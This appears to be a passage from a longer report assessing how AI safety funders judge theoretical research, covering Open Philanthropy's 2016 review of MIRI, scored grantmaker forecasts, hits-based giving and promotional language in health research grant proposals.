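MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months for review. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because a grant would pay for more people like them. Two of four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The advisers were Paul Christiano, who now runs ARC, and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were external reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and its relevance to safety. The advisers and grant-makers then met for a day to compare impressions.

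Most reviewers found the work non-trivial but unimpressive. One wrote that a competent graduate student could derive the main results of a paper on learning from delayed feedback "in a day or two". The main exception was the paper *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*. Its external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. An adviser also found it impressive but was "really unexcited about this as safety research", expecting future AI systems to rely more on rules of thumb than on proofs.

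Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had made limited progress. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The reviewed work was only part of MIRI's output, which included about ten papers on its agendas in the 15 months to March 2016. Open Philanthropy also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative" for AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

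Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted many of the criticisms. His *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) traces most of the disagreement about priorities to two questions that reviewers could not settle by checking proofs. Both sides expected that, by default, people would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human AI reasons. Soares thought AI would be much harder to align without that understanding than the advisers did, and that basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI people built first.

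### Would good work have looked any different?

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. Before the reviews, Soares estimated the probability that external reviewers would rate each paper "bad", "meh" or "good". The last column is a rough reading of the published reviews, since the reviewers did not use these grades.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | External reviews |
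|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | One good |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two meh |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two bad |

On this reading, Soares's forecasts have a Brier score of 0.22, the same as if he had given every grade a one in three chance. His biggest miss was the favourable review, which he had given a 10% chance. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one reported several problems in the main proof of the delayed feedback paper. The reviewer suspected the authors could repair it, and a MIRI researcher published clarifications. MIRI (2016) called the reviews "mostly in line" with these predictions, which is true of their general tone. Five reviews are too few to say much about Soares's calibration.

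His warning still matters, because an unfavourable review is weak evidence if good work would probably have received one too. Suppose reviewers dislike 80% of papers that contain real progress and 95% of papers that don't. A funder who starts with a 30% chance that a paper contains real progress should lower it only to 27% after a bad review, but raise it to 63% after a good one. So if MIRI was right about reviewers, criticism should have reduced a funder's confidence in its work only slightly, while praise should have increased it a great deal.

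Yudkowsky had made the problem harder in comments he sent before the reviews. He expected useful safety techniques to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He thought a difficult proof usually meant that MIRI was still confused about the subject. He may be right about how conceptual progress works, but this leaves outsiders with little means of telling an important simple idea from a trivial one. Soares suggested a better test, though one that takes years. He hoped that people could judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions more objectively as it built up a record of solving, or failing to solve, the problems it had chosen.

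A commenter on MIRI's 2016 fundraising appeal found the warning unconvincing. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, so it could hardly have expected fairer reviewers. If even they didn't see the value, the commenter wrote, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

Soares replied that he had communicated badly. Dewey had asked which specific AI failures would follow if nobody understood logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer such questions directly, but said he should have explained that MIRI mostly doesn't choose problems that way. He had also meant to warn that the papers themselves provided little evidence about MIRI's output, but Open Philanthropy thought he was warning only about the external reviewers. MIRI had submitted another paper, on how agents can learn to predict each other, and Soares thought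 there was at least a 40% chance that external reviewers would rate it good. Open Philanthropy left it out of the review because it didn't meet other criteria. Reviewing that paper would have better tested MIRI's technical ability, but not whether its agenda could make AI safer.

### Reasons for a third of the money

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. Since it remained unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research, it relied mainly on other reasons:

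- **Doubt about its own judgement.** Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about such problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.
- **People and variety.** MIRI could bring more researchers into a small field, and its unusual pessimism might expose weaknesses in standard approaches.
- **Past influence.** MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI the right values since 2001, when very few others were.

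The grant also rewarded MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude. It did not publish a probability of success or an estimate of the benefit, so there was no impact claim that anyone could later score.

These reasons are sensible, but most of them would support a modest grant to almost any serious group with unusual ideas. Past influence is more specific to MIRI and easier to check. It is evidence that MIRI could identify important problems early, which is a different skill from solving them.

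### Logical induction

A new result from MIRI soon tested the reviewers' judgement. *Inductive Coherence* describes a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the chances of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The delayed feedback paper describes a way to learn from patterns, for example to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a one in ten chance after seeing many earlier digits. Each method was fairly simple, but the obvious ways to achieve one aim ruled out the other. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method that achieves both, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, and sets them so that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

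MIRI reported that the two papers had led directly to this result. One external reviewer had wrongly predicted that the delayed feedback paper would not lead to significant future work. Another came closer. This reviewer was not optimistic about *Inductive Coherence*, but noticed that MIRI was struggling to reconcile two notions of good reasoning and could imagine becoming "more excited about" the outcome. MIRI explained that the hard step was noticing the conflict between the two methods, while the proof in the delayed feedback paper took less than a week. Reviewers who assessed each paper separately, and asked how hard it would be to reproduce, were likely to miss that step.

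In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million it had declined to give in 2016. Its main stated reason was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety. It had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. The critic from the fundraising discussion had bet $1,000 at even odds that the next review would not be more favourable to MIRI's research. He lost, and the winner gave the money to MIRI.

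If praise was as rare as Soares had predicted, one enthusiastic review was good evidence of quality, but how good depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. If ten researchers each had a 5% chance of loving a paper without much merit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would. The review was also weaker evidence about safety than about mathematics. Open Philanthropy said that, given its advisers' views, it was on balance still sceptical of the research's value, though it now found the case for a "nontrivial chance" of extreme value much more robust. In 2016 it had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, and said renewal would then probably require a stronger case for relevance, impressive results in machine learning, or some new kind of impact. It renewed its support after one year, largely because its view of the mathematics had improved.

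### Dewey's 10%

Earlier in 2017, Dewey had published his own assessment, which included the probability missing from the 2016 decision. If the agenda reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, he thought there was about a 20% chance that it would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other research to make the agenda unnecessary.

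Dewey's 10% is conditional on MIRI's theory reaching maturity, so it mainly covers the later factors in an impact claim, such as whether the solution applies to real AI. If the chance of reaching maturity had been 20%, the overall chance would have been 2%. Dewey's figure is therefore not comparable with Christiano's 10% for ARC, which is the chance of achieving its goals in time.

Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply. He could find no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The leading example, a model of a perfect agent called AIXI, had been around for years without practical use. He also thought that more AI researchers would have supported the agenda if it were very promising, and he saw more promise in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. But he respected MIRI's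 researchers enough to think there was more than a 1% chance that they were closer to the truth than he was.

Soares replied that AIXI was a poor comparison because it mostly combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the example of Bayesian probability, which helps engineers understand learning methods that only approximate it. Another reader compared the agenda to temporal logic, a formal language for stating when each part of a program may act. Programmers use it to prevent clashes between processes that share data, although it describes only one aspect of the software. These examples weaken Dewey's objection by showing how MIRI's theory could be useful without fully describing an AI, but they don't make it much more likely that this particular theory would be useful.

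A third commenter suggested that Christiano's proposals for learning from human judgement might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in them. The commenter also pointed out that all four technical advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Christiano replied that many of the difficulties in his approach would eventually arise in MIRI's too.

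Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size for people to keep learning whether its agenda mattered, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

### Larger grants and less to review

MIRI did grow, and Open Philanthropy's support grew with it.

| Year of grant | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
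| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

The four grants total $14.6 million. The 2019 grant, whose amount Good Ventures lists, supplemented the 2017 grant. For the last two grants, Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee, and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. The 2020 grant provided nearly eight times as much per year as the 2016 grant, although the published case had changed little since 2017. According to MIRI (2020), Open Philanthropy's money, including $1.46 million from a partnership with the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, would cover about 60% of MIRI's budget for the next two years.

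In 2017 MIRI began new, engineering-heavy lines of research alongside agent foundations. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains its decision to keep results private by default, so outsiders could not repeat the 2016 review on the unpublished work. In December 2020, eight months after MIRI announced its largest grant, Soares reported that the new directions had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in this research to make it their main effort.

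Within a year of the 2016 review, MIRI had started putting much of its effort into research that the reviewers hadn't assessed. A grant for general support can therefore end up funding a lot of work that the funder never reviewed. The failure of MIRI's newer research doesn't show that the reviewers were right, because they had assessed agent foundations, which MIRI continued to study.

By January 2024, MIRI thought the whole field of alignment was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) names public communication and policy change as MIRI's new top priority, though MIRI still supported some technical research. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that a catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended the most advanced AI research.

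### Scoring the judgements of 2016

MIRI's clearest target was one it set itself, a fully "naturalized" version of AIXI by 2020, which Soares called a very ambitious benchmark. AIXI has unlimited computing power and stands outside the world it reasons about, whereas a naturalized version would be part of that world. MIRI missed the target. Open Philanthropy also shared the hope that MIRI might do more convincing work on machine learning, but according to the wiki page *Agent foundations*, MIRI cancelled that agenda when the two researchers leading it left.

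Soares's belief that basic research could change which kind of AI came first also looks wrong so far. He hoped that ideas like logical induction would lead developers to more understandable designs. Ten years later, the most capable systems still come from deep learning, and developers train them partly on human judgements, which is close to the approach Dewey preferred. But we still don't know whether Dewey was right about which approach is better, because he was asking about AI far more capable than today's. Even Christiano thinks existing methods might break down before AI gets that far.

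The advisers' consensus about deep learning was a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2036. Its condition looks much more likely to be met than it did in 2016, given how soon Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive. It is harder to judge whether the theory would then help. Soares never offered these algorithms as practical software, so it would prove little if a commercial AI system didn't use logical induction. Logical induction would be more likely to matter by influencing other theory. ARC's estimators address the similar problem of predicting a calculation's result without carrying it out in full, but that doesn't prove that logical induction influenced them.

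Open Philanthropy's guess that MIRI would be useful in unpredictable ways has held up better. Researchers are still working on the shutdown problem, which Soares and colleagues posed in 2015 and which the review did not cover. In 2018 MIRI listed a forthcoming paper on "inner alignment" among its recent agent foundations work. The paper, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, including Garrabrant, is about the danger that a trained system will pursue a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. That danger arises in deep learning, and people who study current models still use the paper's vocabulary. A reviewer who had read only the five results of 2016 would have had little reason to expect the paper.

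The central finding, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research, can't be scored yet. MIRI's later pessimism doesn't confirm it, because MIRI came to agree that its theory would not be ready in time but also expected that the research Open Philanthropy preferred would fail.

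## What AI safety funders' own forecasts and grant reviews show

One decision, such as Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, isn't enough to measure a funder's foresight, but a few records cover many grants and provide better evidence. Open Philanthropy has scored hundreds of its own forecasts. Nuño Sempere, who made the GovAI estimate, has reviewed one fund's grants and tested how consistently researchers value another fund's grants.

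### Open Philanthropy's scored forecasts

Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their internal write-up, each with a probability and a deadline. Prieto counted 2,850 of these by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had judged 382 true and 361 false. They had left 115 unassessed, for example because the wording was too vague, and had not yet dealt with the other 487.

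| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 20–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 40–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 60–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| Above 90% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts are well calibrated except for those with the highest probabilities, where only five of eight came true. If each of those eight events had a 90% chance of happening, three or more would fail to happen only about 4% of the time, so staff were probably overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Eight outcomes are too few to show how overconfident they were. By Prieto's method of calculating intervals, the true success rate for such forecasts could plausibly be from 35% to 83%.

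The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. It breaks down as follows, where b is the share of all predicted events that happened:

Brier score = miscalibration + b(1 − b) − resolution

Here b is 51%, so b(1 − b) is 0.25, which is the resolution perfect foresight would have given. The actual resolution was 0.037, which leaves about 0.004 for miscalibration, equivalent to a typical gap of six percentage points between the stated probabilities and the results. Someone would get the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, one in which 69% happen and one in which 31% happen. The forecasts are useful, but they account for only about 15% of the variation in outcomes.

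Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting guide, suspects that people can become calibrated just by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that good resolution requires research. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether better resolution would be worth the extra time.

### Why accuracy about hiring says little about impact

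Prieto's example forecasts are mostly about events closely tied to the grant. Staff gave a 70% chance that one grantee would have employees in at least two more European countries by 2018, and an 80% chance that they would want to renew another grant. A theoretical research group could hire everyone it planned to, publish on time and win a renewal without making AI any safer. Someone could therefore be perfectly calibrated about such events and still overestimate a project's impact a hundredfold.

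One example forecast comes closer to measuring the value of the work, giving a 75% chance that a trusted expert would call it "very good" after two years. But the result depends on which expert the funder trusts, as it did when one enthusiastic reader of the logical induction paper helped MIRI win a much larger grant.

Theoretical research usually has a low chance of success, so the most relevant forecasts are those of 10% or less. Open Philanthropy staff made 44 of these, with an average probability of 6%, and five (11%) came true, which gives no sign that staff overestimate small chances. But staff are encouraged to make predictions about their worries as well as their hopes, so some of these forecasts may be about bad outcomes rather than successes. 44 forecasts are also too few to tell whether a project with a stated 1% chance of success really has a 0.1% chance.

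The staff who made the predictions usually scored them too, because they were the ones in contact with the grantee. They also chose what to predict, and Prieto suggests that longer-range forecasts may have been no less accurate because staff attempted them only when the outcome looked predictable. Only 13% of the forecasts were for four or more years ahead. The results also combine all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including vaccines and hen welfare. Staff log forecasts only for grants they have approved, so nobody can use the forecasts to check whether the projects Open Philanthropy funded did better than those it turned down.

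Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed its fund for outside forecasting work on 30 March 2026, but says its own grantmakers still make predictions. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) is more open about its forecasts. It publishes them on its grant pages and has put some on the forecasting site Metaculus, where outsiders can give their own probabilities.

### A review of 23 small grants

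The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, many to individuals working on AI safety. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked for public evidence of how 23 of the fund's grants had turned out at least two years after they were paid.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
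| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. Sempere puts the success rate at 30–40%, which is closer to those 11 grants' share of the money (41%). The six grants with little information matter more than this difference, because the success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded. They also received over a third of the money. Sempere at first took the lack of public results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

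He also left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest. His method was a quick search of Google and two online forums, which he described as getting 80% of the value for 20% of the time. He kept most of the individual assessments private to avoid hurting people whose risky projects had failed, so outsiders can check very few of his judgements.

The two assessments Sempere published show that success in the table is only loosely related to impact. One grant gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His nine videos over the next two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He said its value probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society more broadly, which he could not measure. The other grant gave $50,000 to a community centre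 in Moscow, which survived and became financially independent. Sempere rated this grant as successful as expected, though he thought the case for its impact was about the same as three years earlier.

"As expected" is also an awkward standard for a fund that takes risks. If a project had a 10% chance of success and failed, the result was as expected, but nobody would call the grant a success. To test the fund's judgement, Sempere would have needed probabilities that its managers wrote down beforehand.

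Sempere's most useful finding for a reviewer may be that grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better. The sample is small, but Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* describes the same pattern as one of its most consistent findings. He also pointed out that if funders rely on track records, people may have to work unpaid until they have one, which favours those who can afford to.

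### Six researchers compare the grants of 2018

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of nine large grants. They judged the grants four years later, when some results were known, so the task was easier than predicting a new proposal's value. They were also meant to estimate each grant's counterfactual value.

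Participants used two methods. In one, they compared grants in pairs, and an app turned the comparisons into a scale. In the other, they compared similar grants with a reference grant, then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave ranges that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value.

In many cases, the two ranges that one person gave for the same grant did not overlap, so at least one of them must have missed the true value. If people's 90% ranges were well calibrated, each would miss only 10% of the time, so at most 20% of pairs would fail to overlap. Sempere thought the ranges were generally too narrow, often covering only a factor of ten. He also admitted that he may not have made clear whether he wanted actual or expected values, which could explain some of this.

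One participant estimated that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%. If that is a relative reduction, ARC's claimed relative reduction of 2% would equal about 67 years of his work. If it is in percentage points, ARC's claimed reduction of 0.4 points would equal about 13 years. The second comparison is much more plausible because ARC has several researchers and a few years to work.

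Many participants assigned most of the total value to one grant. One researcher gave the GovAI grant 71% of the value, 3.3 times as much as the second-ranked grant. Participants broadly agreed that some grants were almost worthless, but they disagreed about how harmful a grant could be. When value is this concentrated, a funder's results depend mostly on whether it picked the best one or two projects.

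### Does agreement mean accuracy?

About a month later, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and then gave new estimates. This time their ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, all six ranges included the values between 48 and 54, but the widest ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and would have overlapped with almost any other range.

Sempere considers the agreement a weak but positive sign of accuracy. The participants may have shared what they knew or deferred to whoever knew most about each grant, and either would improve the estimates. They may also have given in to social pressure. He chose participants whose judgement he already trusted, and before they started he sent them a summary of the grants that included some of his own opinions. He also accidentally collected averages before the discussion and medians after it, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable.

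Discussion can remove disagreement without removing the errors people share. Suppose half the variance in each person's error comes from something all six share, such as the same mistaken theory of how research reduces risk, and the other half is independent. If they settle on their average estimate, their disagreement disappears, but the typical error falls by only 24%. If all the errors were independent, it would fall by 59%.

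Sempere suggested getting independent estimates from a second group, or from one person known for good judgement. Agreement between the two groups would be better evidence than agreement within one, especially if the second group had different views about AI. It would still not show that either group was right about existential risk, because both could share a mistake that no grant outcome has yet exposed.

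### Hits-based giving

Sempere thought a success rate of 30–40% could mean that the Long-Term Future Fund was taking the right amount of risk. Holden Karnofsky had set out the reasoning for Open Philanthropy in 2016, calling it "hits-based giving". On this view, a few enormous successes account for most of the good a funder does and can make up for many failures. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

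In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He also cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for research on crops that led to the Green Revolution, which people credit with saving over a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that these could be rare successes among a much larger number of forgotten failures, but argued that each donor would probably have been on a fairly short list of the leading philanthropists interested in their issue.

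A hits-based funder gives up several usual protections against bad choices. Karnofsky did not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a written case that would persuade outsiders, because he thought these rules would have excluded the best grants in history. He recognised that such a funder would often look overconfident and might actually be overconfident. To reduce this risk, he had staff study a field in depth and look for the best objections.

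A long list of failures is consistent with both a good hits-based funder and a bad one. Suppose each hit prevents 20,000 deaths and every grant costs $1 million. A funder whose grants fail 95% of the time prevents 1,000 deaths per grant on average, twice as many as Karnofsky's safe grant. A funder whose grants fail 98% of the time prevents 400, fewer than the safe grant.

Coefficient Giving still follows this approach but has become more cautious about its own estimates. It suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic", and treats this as a reason to favour lower-risk grants in some cases. It also says it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. That rule should make later scoring easier, but it could exclude early theoretical work by researchers who don't yet know what a solution would be. Its listed disappointments include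 many scientific projects that finished their research without materially advancing their field, but it does not give a hit rate.

### How many grants it takes to find out

An evaluator could try to tell a 5% hit rate from a 2% one by counting each funder's hits and passing those who reach a set number. Some funders with a 2% rate will pass by luck, and some with a 5% rate will fail. The table gives the chance of each error if the grants are independent.

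| Grants | Hits expected at 2% | Hits expected at 5% | Hits needed to pass | Chance that a 2% funder passes | Chance that a 5% funder fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 26% | 28% |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 14% | 26% |
| 200 | 4 | 10 | 7 | 11% | 12% |
| 410 | 8.2 | 20.5 | 14 | 4% | 5% |

Keeping both errors to 5% or less therefore takes about 400 grants, far more than the 23 in Sempere's review. A funder with a 5% hit rate would have a 31% chance of no hits in 23 grants, and a funder with a 2% hit rate would have a 63% chance.

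Large funders make grants in these numbers. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and at that rate Coefficient Giving would reach 410 in under two years. But if only one grant in ten went to theoretical research, it would take 18 years to make 410 theoretical grants, and it could take years more to see which were hits. If superintelligence arrives as soon as Christiano thinks it might, a funder will not have time to measure its hit rate on theoretical grants.

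Real grants would also give less information than the table assumes, because several projects may depend on the same idea and fail together, and because hits differ in size. If nine hits in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 100, the average hit is worth 10.9. A funder with five hits has a 59% chance of having none of the large ones, and would then underestimate the average by a factor of about 11.

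Counting how often grants succeed also requires a list of failures. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), Wildeford offered $1,500 for a study that would answer the question in his title. By contrast, Manifund argues in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that a few successes can prove the value of its programme, which gives experts budgets to make grants quickly. Manifund describes a selection of its best grants but also links to a complete list.

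Manifund's leading example began with theoretical research. In 2023 its grantmakers gave $143,000 to the founders of Timaeus, who wanted to use a mathematical theory of learning to explain how networks develop structure during training. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and divides this by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a return of 53 times. At that rate, the original grant would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on its entire grantmaking programme.

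This shows that Manifund found a promising group before a much larger funder did, which takes skill. But the return is measured in money raised, and the $32 million from Coefficient Giving is a cost as well as a sign of its confidence in the group. If the research turns out to have no effect on risk, the 53-fold return will show only how well Manifund predicted another funder's decisions.

An earlier Manifund review was smaller but more balanced. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) discussed three grants he liked and three he thought fitted the programme less well, describing his views as "low-confidence, hot takes". Some of the second group went to organisations he admired that already had other funders, so he was judging whether Manifund was the right source of the money more than whether the research worked.

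### Comparing grants without a GiveWell

GiveWell estimates how much good health charities do per dollar and publishes its reasoning. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked whether anyone did the same for AI safety, with estimates such as "$10 million to this organisation would reduce extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%". Michael Dickens replied that nobody could do it with anything like GiveWell's rigour, because people would have to make up the inputs, readers would disagree with those inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. He still thought people should make more of these estimates.

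Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, added that the field changes too fast. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while a line of AI safety research can go out of fashion in a few years. Austin Chen of Manifund said that the largest funders don't need to publish their analyses to attract money, and that criticism is uncomfortable in a small field where people know one another. Longview Philanthropy does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but mainly to advise donors who give more than $100,000 a year.

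An independent evaluator could solve the problem if incentives were its only cause. Manifund tried this with its *GiveWell for AI safety* project, which ended after about 20 hours with a classification of organisations by how they hope to help. The author found six groups seeking donations for work on the safety of superintelligent AI, several of them theoretical, and was "pretty unsure how to rank" them. More hours would have helped, but the author would still have needed to estimate whether each theory would apply to real systems. Neel Nanda suggested a more modest approach: evaluators state their assumptions about AI and estimate what an extra million dollars would do if those assumptions hold.

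Some people compare grants by asking how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how 50 people with experience in AI alignment valued various goods relative to one new technical alignment researcher from a training programme such as MATS. The median answer implied that a researcher was as valuable as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker, though individual answers varied widely.

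Other answers were harder to accept. By the medians, a 5-point improvement in US AI policy was worth only about $8.1 million, or 13 technical academics. One commenter thought respondents were massively overrating the alignment community relative to the US government. Another said adding a place at MATS cost only a fifth to a quarter of $100,000, which makes the programme look like a bargain, although the survey question was about a typical graduate and an extra place may go to a weaker one. The results record what people in the field believe and can't show whether a researcher reduces risk.

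Funding is growing faster than the number of people who can assess proposals. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion to AI in 2026 and each new grantmaker to move at least $30 million in their first year. A colleague, Julian Hazell, commented that the field was already accepting less rigorous investigations than a year earlier. In *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, Brooks (2026) announced a public database of projects meant to help funders find and evaluate opportunities.

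Automated forecasting is another response. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch ran its AI forecaster on 18 proposals open on 31 July 2026. The forecaster estimated the chance that outside groups would put each proposal's new work to some definite use by the end of 2028 with no donation, partial funding and full funding. The difference between the chances with and without a donation is an estimate of the donation's counterfactual effect.

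Two of the proposals were for theoretical research. Abram Demski studies tiling agents, a theory of how an agent could trust the successors it builds. The forecaster estimated a 22% chance that two AI safety groups would adopt this work with nothing from the donor, and 33% with the full $144,000. For Thane Ruthenis's project on models of the world, the forecaster estimated that $200,000 would raise the chance of adoption by one recognised group from 21% to 34%.

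These forecasts are more specific than most impact claims, and anyone can score them in 2029. But adoption by other safety researchers is weak evidence that a developer will use the work, or that it would reduce risk if one did. The estimated effect of a donation is harder to test than the forecast. If Demski gets the full amount and two groups adopt his research, nobody will know whether they would have adopted it without the money. To check the 11-point difference, donors would have to choose at random which of many similar proposals to fund, then compare how often outsiders adopted the funded and unfunded work.

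## Health research grants: what applicants promise and what reviewers predict

AI safety funders have made too few theory grants to show how well they choose them. Health research has far more data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around $50 billion a year, mostly on competitive grants, and researchers have used its archives to study the language of successful applications and the accuracy of reviewers' scores.

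### The language of proposals

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (*Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, 2022) studied the adjectives in 901,717 abstracts of projects that NIH funded from 1985 to 2020. They counted an adjective as hype if writers could often have removed it or used a neutral word without losing information. Of the 139 hype adjectives they found, 130 became more common. The share of abstracts with at least one hype adjective rose from 72% to 97%, and by 2020 "novel" appeared in 36% of abstracts. Adjectives overall did not become more frequent, so applicants had changed which ones they used.

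This doesn't prove that applicants were promising more. Words lose force with overuse, so "novel" may now mean little more than "new". NIH also tells reviewers to score significance and innovation, which encourages applicants to use similar words. Because the archive contains only successful applications, Millar and colleagues could not test whether hype helped anyone get a grant.

*Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers rejected proposals as well as funded ones. It applies the same word list to 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, and 3,210 to NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). At Novo Nordisk, one more promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after controlling for the applicant's record and the type of grant.

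That is a large change in style, since a typical proposal has only about one such word per hundred. In a companion study of medical proposals, *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that promotional words made up 0.93% of successful NIH applications and 0.89% of unsuccessful ones, a difference of three or four words in an 8,500-word application. They estimated that an applicant who used promotional words at a rate one standard deviation above average would have had about a 22% chance of funding instead of 20%.

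The extra hype may have been justified. Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more of it combined earlier work in more unusual ways, and that the resulting papers appeared in more prominent journals. But promotional language may also impress editors and readers. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* reports a pattern consistent with this. If promotional language attracts both grants and citations, a funder who checks promises against citations could mistake exaggeration for accuracy.

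Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, and a language model then rated most of the proposals as less positive. No human reviewers took part, so it remains unclear whether toning down a proposal would reduce its chances of funding.

### Promises that applicants don't believe

Interviews provide more direct evidence of exaggeration. British and Australian research councils used to require applicants to describe the likely benefits of their work outside universities. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics about these statements. Times Higher Education reports that all 50 were senior staff at two research-intensive universities. Many admitted to embellishing the statements or called them made-up stories, and one said it was virtually impossible to win an Australian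 grant without lying.

Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) report in *Impact sensationalism*, their summary of the work, that academics in theoretical and pure research felt the conflict most. A British professor told them, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." British policy allowed applicants to explain why they expected no impact, but many evidently did not think that was safe.

The interviews show why people exaggerate, but not how often or by how much. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could recognise implausible claims. Neither he nor his critics compared the statements with what the projects later achieved. The temptation to exaggerate may be stronger in AI safety, where funders usually pay for theory because of its expected impact, whereas the councils treated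 impact as secondary to research quality.

### Proposals written with language models

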